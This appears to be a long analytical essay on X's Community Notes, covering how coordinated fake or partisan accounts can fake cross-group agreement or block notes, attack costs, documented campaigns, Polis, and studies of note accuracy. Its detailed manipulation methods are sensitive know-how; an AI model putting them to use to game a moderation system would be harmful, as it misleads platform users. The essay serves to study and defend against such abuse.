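Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings, so the model places an account on the left if it has rated notes the way people on the left do, regardless of who controls it. One group could therefore run accounts with opposite rating histories and have all of them rate the same note helpful. The model would treat this as agreement between opponents.

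*Gaming Consensus*, a paper by researchers from Stanford and X's Community Notes team, calls this "synthetic consensus." Any system that learns people's viewpoints from their behavior can be misled by people who fake that behavior, so this isn't a bug that X could fix.

The researchers first tested whether fake accounts could spread out across the viewpoint scale. They ran the test on data X had published by late January 2025, not on the live system. The data contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. They added 100 simulated accounts with 100 ratings each, aiming to space them evenly between −0.5 and +0.5. The accounts ended up between about −0.4 and +0.4, covering both sides but not the extremes.

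The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift a note's intercept past 0.40. They looked at notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. At each step they added the single rating that would raise the intercept most. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten such ratings could lift past the threshold:

| Notes with an intercept below | Fake accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and +1 |
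|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (about the level for "Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

An attacker could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, according to the paper's headline figure. This assumes fake accounts at the extremes of the viewpoint line, which the simulated accounts did not reach. For the range they did reach, the figure is 7.0%.

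Most of the vulnerable notes already had above-average scores, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected were vulnerable. The attack therefore works best on notes that already have some real support. Some of these may be accurate notes that deserved to appear, since a low score does not make a note false. The calculation uses only the intercept. In the example above, the limit on the note factor raised the number of accounts needed from two to nine, so applying that limit here might lower these percentages.

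### When "Not Helpful" helps

The researchers also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose that ten people at −0.5 have all rated a note 1. A flat line at a height of 1 fits their ratings perfectly. Then someone at −1 rates the note 0. The best line now slopes up from left to right, and without penalties it reaches a height of 2 at viewpoint zero. The model in effect predicts high ratings from the right because the far left rated the note low.

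This can happen only if the earlier raters are close together on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side. A line this steep would also exceed the limit on the note factor. The quirk is therefore probably not much of a threat in practice, but it shows how little information the model has about a side that has not voted.

### What does $30.50 pay for?

The researchers estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50. Each of the ten accounts needs a verified phone number, at about $3 a month on a cheap prepaid plan. The labor to cast the ten ratings adds 50 cents at California's minimum wage.

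This estimate leaves out some costs. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and paying for ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. Giving each account a history of 100 ratings would add $50 at the same wage. But an attacker could spread these costs over many notes by reusing the accounts. Even a few hundred dollars per note would be cheap for a government or a well-funded campaign, so the core formula offers little protection through cost alone.

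### X's defenses against faked agreement

The percentages and the price apply only to the core formula. X's full system includes several other checks:

- **Correlated ratings:** The software looks for accounts that rate together unusually often. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate scores without them to see which notes change a lot.
- **Very active raters:** X recalculates each note's intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that score too low on this test must collect more ratings.
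- **Support on both sides:** A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of viewpoint zero, and sometimes more.

The third check would stop the two accounts in the first example, but it adds little against an attacker whose accounts are already spread over both sides. The other two checks work better the more an attacker reuses accounts, because the pattern gets clearer and the accounts become more active. They are probably weakest against someone who needs only one note, for example on the day before an election.

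BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that X also extended its search for coordinated accounts in a May 2025 update to cover coordination between note writers and raters.

The attacker's success could also be short-lived. A note that appears under a post attracts more raters, and if they find it unhelpful, the note can lose its status. The attacker would have to keep adding ratings to outweigh theirs. But a false note on a fast-spreading post could cause harm within a few hours.

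The study led to the most promising defense. The attack works because people choose which notes to rate, so an attacker can send every account to the same note. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. It now calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note does not get helpful status.

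If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for each one asked. Ten ratings would then take 1,000 accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. The 1% is the researchers' illustration, not a measurement of how well X's check works. Still, random selection prevents attackers from choosing which notes they are asked about, while everyone can go on rating whatever they like.

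The alternatives have clearer drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would keep out some honest contributors, and a higher threshold would delay good notes. The researchers also considered adding more viewpoint factors, but worried that the model might then bridge differences in writing style or humor. Hiding the data would make the model's behavior harder for attackers to predict, but it would stop outsiders from finding weaknesses like this one.

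Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so they have an interest in presenting its defenses favorably. But the paper also describes in detail how Community Notes could fail, and X has released the new check in its open code.

### Why blocking is easier

Blocking a note requires much less deception than faking agreement, because a note can fail when only one side rejects it. The attackers do not have to pose as people who disagree with each other, so a real political faction can block a note with its own accounts.

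Suppose five people at −0.5 and five at +0.5 have all rated a note 1. Its intercept is 0.8, far above the threshold of 0.40. Attackers rating it 0 from the +0.5 side would need 21 accounts to bring the intercept below the threshold. But six are enough to block the note, because fewer than half of the ratings on that side are then positive and the note factor passes its limit. That limit raises the number of accounts needed to fake agreement from two to nine, but lowers the number needed to block it from 21 to six.

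*Gaming Consensus* also calculates that a handful of hostile ratings could bring many published notes below the threshold. X gives these notes a little protection by letting a note that reached 0.40 keep its status, in some cases, until it falls below 0.39. But attackers can also add negative tags to their ratings, and enough of these tags raise the required intercept to 0.50.

### A simulation with known answers

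Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, used simulated raters to study how often the algorithm fails to publish good notes. They couldn't measure this directly from real data because nobody knows how helpful each note truly is. In the simulation, they gave each note a true level of helpfulness and a political lean, and each rater a viewpoint and a degree of leniency.

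They then generated about 1.84 million ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. The mix of helpful and unhelpful ratings matched X's, as did the number of ratings per note and per rater. They ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared its decisions with the true values. They counted a note as deserving to appear if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its lean was between −0.5 and +0.5.

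The algorithm made many mistakes even when every rater was honest. In a small test where 2,000 people each rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the notes that deserved to appear. In a larger test with realistic numbers of ratings, it missed 30–40% under the most favorable conditions and usually more than 40% otherwise. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it missed over 80%. Missing ratings probably explain much of the difference between the two tests, although the researchers also made the notes more varied in the larger one.

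Some of the notes it published should not have appeared. In the favorable conditions, these errors hardly mattered, because published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. But when notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the published ones fell short of the true standard.

Next, Truong and colleagues added "bad raters," who rated truly helpful notes as unhelpful but otherwise behaved honestly and did not coordinate. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only a few notes, all of them unhelpful.

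Truong and colleagues attribute this collapse to the filter that removes people whose ratings often differ from the final labels. Below about 12%, the filter caught most of the bad raters. Above that level, there were enough of them to change the labels, which made their ratings look accurate. But the results were much the same when the researchers switched the filter off, so its failure can be only part of the explanation.

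Coordinated bad raters did more selective damage by attacking only helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of all raters, they blocked every helpful note on that side. The share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to about 1%, while notes on the other side were hardly affected. Fewer attackers were needed when honest raters were polarized or mainly rated notes from one side. Blocking 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on the conditions.

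### How far can the simulation be trusted?

The simulated attackers were unrealistically capable, since real partisans will misjudge some notes and ignore others. The attackers knew exactly which notes were helpful and which side each one favored, and in the main tests of coordinated attacks they took every chance to rate a target unfairly. The researchers also assumed two groups of equal size that disagreed along a single dimension, and they did not model X's checks for coordinated ratings.

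The X data behind the simulation contained about 1.15 million raters, so an attack by 5% of them would require almost 58,000 people, and one by 20% would require about 231,000. The numbers would be lower if only active raters counted, but breaking the whole system would still take a huge operation.

Most attackers would want something much smaller, such as removing the notes from one politician's posts. To do that, they need to make up a large share of the people who rate those notes, not of all raters. The simulation doesn't cover this case, because it assigned raters to notes at random. The earlier example of six accounts suggests that a small group could succeed, at least on notes with few ratings.

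### Five accounts and a Telegram channel

Indicator found such a group in the United Kingdom's 2024 election. Five accounts worked together against notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets as unhelpful. They also wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

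Notes on these tweets lost their helpful status more often than usual. Indicator describes this as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. It could not tell who was behind the accounts, and X did not respond to its questions.

It is hard to know how many of the notes disappeared because of these five accounts. A note on a prime minister's tweet during an election will attract many raters, and genuine Conservatives had their own reasons to reject it. The group also failed in some of its attempts, and some of its objections were justified. So although five accounts are a tiny fraction of all raters, the case does not establish that blocking is even easier than in the simulation. A good test would be to rerun X's public code without the five accounts' ratings and see which notes would have stayed up.

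Other campaigns have recruited real people. In March 2025, the operator of a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked the channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of its X posts as unhelpful. The post made the unsupported claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost that status about a day after the appeal. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another called The General. X did not respond in this case either.

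It isn't clear how many subscribers could rate notes or did so, and the note might have lost its status without them. Still, the episode shows why blocking is hard to police. The subscribers may have been real people with consistent views who honestly disliked the note. If so, their ratings were coordinated but not fake, and software would have trouble telling them from an ordinary burst of disagreement after a note appears.

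The field evidence shows that people try to block notes, but not how often they succeed. The simulation shows how the algorithm could fail, but its thresholds are not reliable estimates for X. Neither supports blaming manipulation for most of the notes that stay hidden, since the simulated algorithm missed many good notes even without attackers, and real notes also fail because raters honestly disagree.

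### Most safeguards work in one direction

X has designed most of its defenses to keep bad notes from appearing. In a statement on its May 2025 update, quoted by Social Media Today, X said that suspicious ratings would no longer contribute to "notes achieving helpful status." Social Media Today takes this to cover campaigns against notes as well, but in that statement X mentioned only efforts to promote them. Similarly, the check on requested ratings can withhold helpful status from a note, but it does not restore a note that attackers have voted down.

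This fits the original developers' preference for missing good notes over showing bad ones. That preference is reasonable when all raters are honest, but it helps anyone who wants to keep notes off a post. X could reduce that advantage by using the requested ratings in both directions. If a random sample of contributors still found a note helpful, a sudden wave of negative ratings from people who had sought it out would not be enough to remove it.

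Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes on one side, which could signal coordinated blocking. But X would need to know which side each note was on, and the algorithm's estimates can be inaccurate. They also suggest encouraging people to rate notes from across the spectrum, since the simulated system was most robust when raters did not choose notes by side.

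### Meta and the supply of cheap accounts

Meta told its Oversight Board that it monitors patterns of behavior among contributors and has not yet detected any coordinated gaming of its notes. In *Community Notes*, its 2026 opinion on Meta's plans to expand the program, the Board was not convinced that the safeguards were adequate for the scale of the threat. A note's status on Meta's platforms does not lock until two weeks after it appears, which gives attackers time to vote it down. The Board recommended that Meta initially leave countries with a history of large disinformation networks out of the expansion. Because Meta does not publish its ratings, outsiders cannot look for groups like the five British accounts.

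The Board also expects AI agents to make it easier to create and manage large numbers of accounts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). This is not evidence of an attack on Community Notes, where each rater also needs a verified phone number from a trusted carrier. In the Stanford and X estimate, phone numbers make up almost the entire cost of an attack. Labor is only 50 cents of the $30.50, so saving labor with AI would not by itself make an attack much cheaper.

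### Could the same attacks work on Polis?

Polis also infers people's groups from their votes, so the same kinds of attack are possible in principle. In an earlier example, group A had 40 members and group B had 10. All of A and only two people in B supported Statement 2, giving it a group-aware consensus of 0.24. Ten more supporters in A would barely change that score.

Suppose that ten new accounts agree with Statement 2 but otherwise vote like members of B. If Polis places them in B, that group's smoothed agreement rate for Statement 2 rises from 3/12 to 13/22. This raises Statement 2's score to 0.58, above the 0.55 for Statement 1, the genuine common ground. The ten accounts could also block Statement 1 by disagreeing with it, which would lower its score to 0.30.

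A larger number of accounts could change the map, perhaps by forming a new group that rejects every statement and lowers every score.

Small consultations are especially vulnerable because a few dozen accounts can make up a large share of the participants. The Computational Democracy Project says that many ways of gaming Polis would be trivial to detect. That is plausible for many accounts that arrive together and cast identical votes, but less so for ten accounts that vote like ordinary members of a group until they reach the statement they want to influence.

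Organizers can make these attacks much harder by choosing the participants, as they did when they recruited more than 1,000 Americans for the Polis 2.0 conversation about AI. In an open consultation, organizers have to rely more on people checking the results. In Taiwan, officials, companies and taxi associations questioned the Uber results in public before the government acted on them.

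## Are the notes that win cross-group agreement true?

Even if nobody manipulates the ratings, people on the left and the right can both rate a false note as helpful. The more often the two sides make the same mistakes, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that a note is true.

### When two groups are better than one

Suppose two groups judge 100 claims, half of which are true. Each group judges 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones correctly. If their errors are independent, both groups are right about a claim with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A claim that both accept is therefore true with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. If the groups always make the same errors, that probability is 70%, the same as with one group.

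| How the groups' errors are related | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Share of jointly accepted claims that are true | Claims on which they split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 35 | 15 | 70% | 0 |
| The same half the time, otherwise independent | 29.75 | 9.75 | 75% | 21 |
| Independent | 24.5 | 4.5 | 84% | 42 |
| Never on the same claim | 20 | 0 | 100% | 60 |

Requiring agreement improves accuracy but leaves out more true claims. The two independent groups split on 42 of the 100 claims, and a bridging rule would show nothing for those. Both groups accept the same 25 or so of the 50 true claims, while a single group would accept 35.

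The bottom row is the best case for bridging, and partisanship can come close to producing it. Suppose the left and the right are each too quick to believe claims that embarrass the other. They will rarely believe the same false claim, so their agreement is better evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, though they will also agree less often.

Both sides may believe the same misconception, or one side may reject an inconvenient truth. X also asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true, so both sides might approve of a false note because it is clear and polite.

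More ratings cannot reveal a mistake that all the raters share. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a version of this for AI agents. If everything the agents know about the truth comes through the same internal representation, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one, and adding agents does not help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which models panels of AI systems, calls the chance that they all agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor." The same reasoning applies to human raters who have all read the same news report. If the report is wrong, adding a thousand more of them would make a note's score more stable but no more accurate.

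### Do raters think for themselves?

X may have made its raters less independent by rewarding them for predicting how notes will turn out. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after X, then called Twitter, introduced this reward in September 2022. The smaller of the two camps of raters shrank from 41.6% to 36.2% of the total, and its members' average distance from the center fell by about a fifth. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

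Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which members of the minority move toward the result they expect. If they are right, some of the agreement across groups reflects guesses about the other side, which makes it weaker evidence of truth than it appears.

But many other things were changing at the time. In October 2022, Twitter also extended notes to all American users and changed owners. The link between viewpoint and rating would also have weakened if people had started to rate more fairly. People who had rated notes before the rule did shift more than people who joined afterward, which fits the conformity explanation. But the difference was small, and the early raters had also experienced the other changes.

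### The vaccine study

The best-known test of accuracy is a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines in the medical journal JAMA. The researchers found that 657 of 45,783 notes from the year beginning December 12, 2022, were about these vaccines. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that they then checked a random sample of 205. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, agreed about accuracy on 96% of the notes before they discussed the rest.

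UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 97.5% of the 205 sampled notes were entirely accurate. Another 2% were partially accurate, because they addressed questions that scientists still debated, and one note (0.5%) was inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited weak ones, such as blogs or tabloids.

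Given the sample size, the true share of accurate notes is probably between about 94% and 99%, which is impressive for anonymous volunteers.

It is less clear how much bridging contributed to this accuracy. The sample seems to have come from notes that X displayed, since 45,783 is only about an eighth of the roughly 365,000 notes that *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) counts for 2023. The study did not compare these with notes that failed to win agreement. If 97% of the failed notes were also accurate, the algorithm would not have improved on the accuracy that writers had already achieved through their own care.

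The subject also made accurate notes easier to write. Adverse events and conspiracy theories made up 88% of the sample, and Nimit Desai, one of the study's authors, said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation." Writers could also link to a large scientific literature on vaccine safety, which they can't do when checking a rumor about last night's airstrike.

X's team nevertheless cites the study as evidence that Community Notes as a whole is accurate, though its paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), mentions that the study covered only COVID-19 and vaccines. Vaccine notes were 1.4% of that year's notes, and people wrote them before X opened the program to AI note writers.

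### Checking notes against Grok

Wack and Warren offer a rough check on other subjects. They collected nearly 48,000 replies from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post was true. After they excluded deleted posts and replies, 29,294 posts remained. Of these, 968 carried a displayed note, and Grok had judged 19,042 true or false.

Their figures make it possible to estimate what happened at each stage:

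| | Grok judged true | Grok judged false | Share judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts with a clear verdict | 9,785 | 9,257 | 49% |
| Posts on which someone wrote a note calling them misleading | about 980 | about 2,350 | 71% |
| Posts on which X displayed such a note | 152 | about 650 | 81% |

By Grok's standard, most of the improvement came from writers, who usually chose posts that deserved a note. The rating process raised the share of false posts by another ten percentage points. A plain vote would probably have helped too, since 54.7% of the ratings on notes about false posts were "helpful," compared with 47.8% on notes about true ones. These results support the rating process but don't show that bridging is more accurate than a vote.

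The 152 posts in the bottom row had 171 displayed notes. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort these notes by type of objection, and no human checked the results. 98 of the notes said that the post's central claim was false, so either the note or Grok was wrong. Another 64 did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that it was out of date. One of these said that "the core story is true." Such a note and its post can both be accurate.

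The 98 conflicts involve at most a tenth of the posts with a displayed note, and Grok may have been wrong in many or all of them. Wack and Warren used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to check a sample of posts that Grok had called true, and it disagreed with Grok on 16% of those it could resolve. The 152 posts are 1.6% of the posts that Grok called true, so even a low error rate could explain every conflict. Grok also usually answered within about a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, when more information was probably available.

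Professional fact-checkers would be a better standard, but they often disagree with one another. In another test that Wack and Warren cite, three professionals rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An audit of contested posts would need a way to handle such disagreements before it could score notes for accuracy.

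### False notes, drafted and displayed

Contributors do write false notes. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, examined 60 notes on a false rumor about the 2026 election in Los Angeles and found that eight supported the rumor. None of the eight won cross-group agreement, but neither did any of the notes correcting the rumor, so the system avoided showing a false note by showing no notes at all.

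A false note can also spread without winning agreement. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review described a false note about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. X never displayed it to the public, but people shared screenshots of the draft as if it were an official correction. The case isn't evidence of how reliable displayed notes are, but readers who saw only a screenshot could not have known the note was only a draft.

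False notes that X did display are much less well documented. An editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, told the Columbia Journalism Review that inaccurate notes had occurred, and the JAMA reviewers found one. This limited documentation doesn't prove that such notes are extremely rare. By October 2026, 267,538 notes calling a post misleading had helpful status. At the 0.5% inaccuracy rate found in the vaccine sample, more than 1,300 of them would be inaccurate.

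X's rules also make a false note harder to answer. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X shows it to other raters and not under the post. The author of an accurate post therefore has to rely on raters to vote the false note down.

### What notes owe to fact-checkers

Agreement between raters may also depend on the work of professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) examined the links in 664,000 English notes written up to January 2025. It excluded notes that defended a post or mentioned ads, spam or phishing. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check, about four times an earlier estimate of 1.2%. The figure was 7% for notes with helpful status and 1% for those rated unhelpful.

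Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. This seems too strong for the system as a whole, because 93% of helpful notes contain no link to a fact-checker. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), a study of 671,358 notes in 79 languages, also finds that raters prefer notes that cite fact-checkers, but describes the overall reliance as minimal.

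The argument is stronger for difficult claims. In the sample Borenstein and colleagues analyzed, notes citing fact-checkers were about twice as likely as notes citing other sources to be on posts tied to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory. A writer can show in one sentence that a photograph is from 2019, but refuting a theory about a secret NASA war plan takes more than 280 characters. A note can instead link to an article that refutes it. Counting links also misses writers who learned something from a fact-check and then cited its original source.

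If raters on the left and the right both accept a note because they trust the same fact-check, their agreement relies on one investigation, and both groups will be wrong if it is wrong. The note may still be very reliable, but its reliability comes from the fact-checker.

Notes on difficult claims could become less accurate or scarcer if fact-checking organizations publish less or close, even if the algorithm doesn't change. According to Stewart and colleagues, Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for these organizations in 2024. After Meta announced that it would end its American partnerships, 30% of the organizations in an industry survey expected to publish less and 8% thought they might close.

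### Why do Republicans get more notes?

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used cross-group agreement to measure misinformation. They studied 218,382 English notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred the posters' party mainly from the accounts they followed. About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. Of these, 10.4% reached helpful status, compared with 6.8% of the notes on posts by Democrats. As a result, Republicans had written 69.8% of the posts with helpful notes, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. Their share was highest for health, at 81.9%, and lowest for the economy, at 63.7%.

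Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading content than Democrats. Earlier studies had found the same but mostly relied on fact-checkers, journalists and academics, who might lean left, whereas a Community Note needs approval from both sides to be rated helpful. Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 tweets. If left-leaning contributors had caused the gap by attacking the right with weak notes, bridging should have narrowed it, but the Republican-to-Democratic ratio grew from 1.5 among proposed notes to 2.3 among those rated helpful.

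The gap could also partly reflect how people rate notes. The study treats helpful status as a stand-in for truth and does not check the notes themselves. Conservative raters may be more willing to accept a correction of their own side than liberal raters are. Democrats' posts may also attract more frivolous notes. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's tweets, and only 13 reached helpful status. That could mean that he seldom misled people, that contributors used notes to argue with him, or that his supporters blocked good corrections.

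Renault and colleagues argue that the makeup of the contributors cannot explain the pattern, but the algorithm does not rule it out. As the earlier comparison of formulas showed, the camp closer to zero on the line of viewpoints has more influence on a note's score, and where zero falls depends on who rates.

Their explanation is still the more likely one for the direction of the gap, because studies that used different judges found a gap in the same direction. But the ratio of 2.3 measures how often notes won agreement, so it doesn't show that Republicans share 2.3 times as much misinformation.

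### Trust is not accuracy

Community Notes could also be popular without being accurate. For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. On the misleading posts, some participants saw a warning with no explanation, attributed either to experts or to the community, while others saw a real note that had reached helpful status.

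On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert warning, 0.57 for the community warning and 0.63 for the note. Trump supporters trusted notes less than Biden supporters did (0.58 versus 0.68), but both groups trusted them more than the expert warning. People seem to have valued the notes' explanations rather than their community source, since they trusted a warning without an explanation slightly less when it came from the community. Professional fact-checkers could therefore get much of the same benefit by explaining their verdicts under the post.

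Participants who saw notes rated the misleading posts 9.6 percentage points more misleading than participants who saw no fact-checks did. For expert warnings, the difference was 7.1 points. Fact-checks also made people less suspicious of posts that had none. This did no harm in the experiment, where all such posts were accurate, but many misleading posts on X have no note. Drolsbach and colleagues found that notes were not significantly better than expert warnings at helping people tell misleading posts from accurate ones.

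The experiment included no notes on accurate posts, so it can't show whether readers would recognize a false note. Readers might trust a false note just as much if it had a confident explanation and a link. The Birdwatch survey has a similar limit, because it measured whether notes changed people's minds, not whether the notes were accurate.

### Do the facts get into the score?

Defenders of bridging say that it removes slant and leaves well-sourced facts. Andreou and Sirivianos did find slant in the notes, with 71.2% leaning toward their writer's own side, compared with the 50% expected by chance. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* supports the claim about sourcing, as its title suggests. Wojcik and colleagues also cite an experiment in which small, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings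 predicted what most fact-checkers would decide.

Critics reply that the formula uses only ratings and doesn't check facts, so a note with the opposite meaning would get the same score if people rated it the same way. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that volunteers lack professional standards of training, method and accountability, and argues that notes should complement fact-checkers, not replace them. The headline experiment is also an imperfect guide to X, because people there choose which notes to rate, mostly on posts they come across while browsing.

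The critics describe the formula correctly, but that doesn't show its results are inaccurate. Facts can still affect the score if raters know the subject or open the links. The vaccine study suggests that this process works well when the claim is clear and good sources exist. The study can't show how well the process works on divisive political claims, where raters have more reason to ignore a good source and may not have one.

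Accuracy figures for displayed notes will also tend to make the system look better than it is, because agreement is easier to reach on some subjects than on others. Andreou and Sirivianos found that words such as "scam," "giveaway" and "airdrop" (a handout of cryptocurrency) were typical of published notes that appealed to both sides, while political terms were typical of those that leaned to one side. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote notes on 20.2% of the posts about politics and government, but X displayed one on only 2.7%. The figures for technology were 15.2% and 5.1%. A wave of fake cryptocurrency giveaways could therefore raise the average accuracy of displayed notes without making the notes on elections any more reliable.

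## Which true corrections never win agreement?

Accurate notes stay hidden on X for two main reasons: one side rejects a note on a divisive political claim despite many ratings, or too few people rate a note because the claim is hard to check. X labels both kinds of note "Needs More Ratings", so the label doesn't show how many accurate notes the agreement requirement keeps hidden.

### How many notes appear?

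By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes. *Gaming Consensus* reports that 7.9% had "Helpful" status, 4.0% had "Not Helpful" status and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

These figures make the system look stricter than it is, partly because they include notes that defend a post, which X never shows to the public. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that such notes make up about 27% of all notes, and that 12.0% of the notes calling a post misleading reached helpful status. The figures also count every note, though a post can attract several and needs only one. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,074 posts with proposed notes in spring 2023 and found that 16.9% of them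 eventually displayed a note.

The share of notes with helpful status has broadly fallen since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), which warns that writers may leave if most of their notes never appear. By March 2025, X users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, and contributors had proposed notes for only 12.5% of them, though each post usually had only one request.

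Some hidden notes are wrong, badly written or unnecessary. To find out how many good corrections are lost, somebody has to check the notes.

### Too few ratings or too little agreement?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data give a rough estimate of how many notes lack enough ratings. Applying X's minimums of five ratings per note and ten per rater removed 23% of notes. The true share is higher, because a note also needs four helpful ratings from each side, or at least eight in total.

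Political notes attract raters more easily than other notes do. Politics accounted for 65.2% of posts with proposed notes but 76.6% of ratings. If political notes are shown less often than others, a general lack of attention is probably not the reason.

### Election posts with accurate notes

The best-known estimate of how many true corrections never win agreement comes from *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The center searched for notes about voting written between January 1 and August 25, 2024. It kept posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total, then narrowed these to 283 posts about the American election that independent fact-checkers had contradicted. It counted notes as accurate if they explained the error, cited a reputable source and matched a fact-check.

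Contributors had proposed an accurate note on 209 of the 283 posts (74%), but X did not show it. Those 209 posts had 2.2 billion views. Only 20 of the 283 displayed a note.

The center says 74% of accurate notes went unseen, but 74% is the share of misleading posts that had an accurate note and didn't show it. Another 54 posts presumably had no note that met the center's standard for accuracy. If all 20 displayed notes met that standard, then 229 posts had an accurate note, and 209 of them (91%) didn't show one.

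The sample is not typical of X, since it covers one divisive subject and includes only claims that fact-checkers had already examined. But the minimum of 150 ratings largely rules out a shortage of raters, so these notes mostly failed for lack of agreement.

NewsGuard found a similar pattern before the 2026 midterms. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 93.1% of the false election posts NewsGuard examined had no note and only 13 had been corrected, which implies a sample of about 188.

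### Divisive topics in 13 countries

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared topics using 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. In the United States, 15.2% of notes calling a post misleading reached helpful status, with almost no difference between left-leaning writers (15.0%) and right-leaning ones (15.4%). The differences between topics were much larger:

- Scams, fraud and impersonation: 39.0%
- Russia's war in Ukraine: 11.7%
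- Presidential candidates and political parties: 6.0%
- The Israeli-Palestinian conflict: 5.5%

They also tested whether an algorithm developed in the United States works elsewhere. For 13 countries, they estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, then compared these estimates with the viewpoint factors that X's algorithm had inferred from note ratings alone. In the United States, an author's left-right position predicted well whether notes on that author's posts had positive or negative factors. In Britain, France, Japan and Brazil, a combination of left-right position and hostility to elites worked nearly as well.

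The algorithm therefore seems to find each country's main political divide, as its designers intended. But this means it withholds notes that split people along that divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system "fails by design" to moderate the most polarizing content.

That conclusion is right about the mechanism, but it was reached without checking whether the hidden notes were accurate. Fewer than 0.1% of the annotated posts from Kamala Harris's campaign account got a note rated helpful, compared with 3% of Elon Musk's. Some of the notes on both accounts' posts were probably political arguments that should have stayed hidden.

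### Zero of 24,000 votes

A rumor about the Los Angeles mayoral election is a clearer test, because anyone could check the facts. On the night of June 3, 2026, the day after the primary, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass. A minute later it added the votes for another group, including the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Pratt received 21,870 votes in that update, more than Bass's 12,850. But someone took a screenshot during that minute, and posts spread across X claiming that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes.

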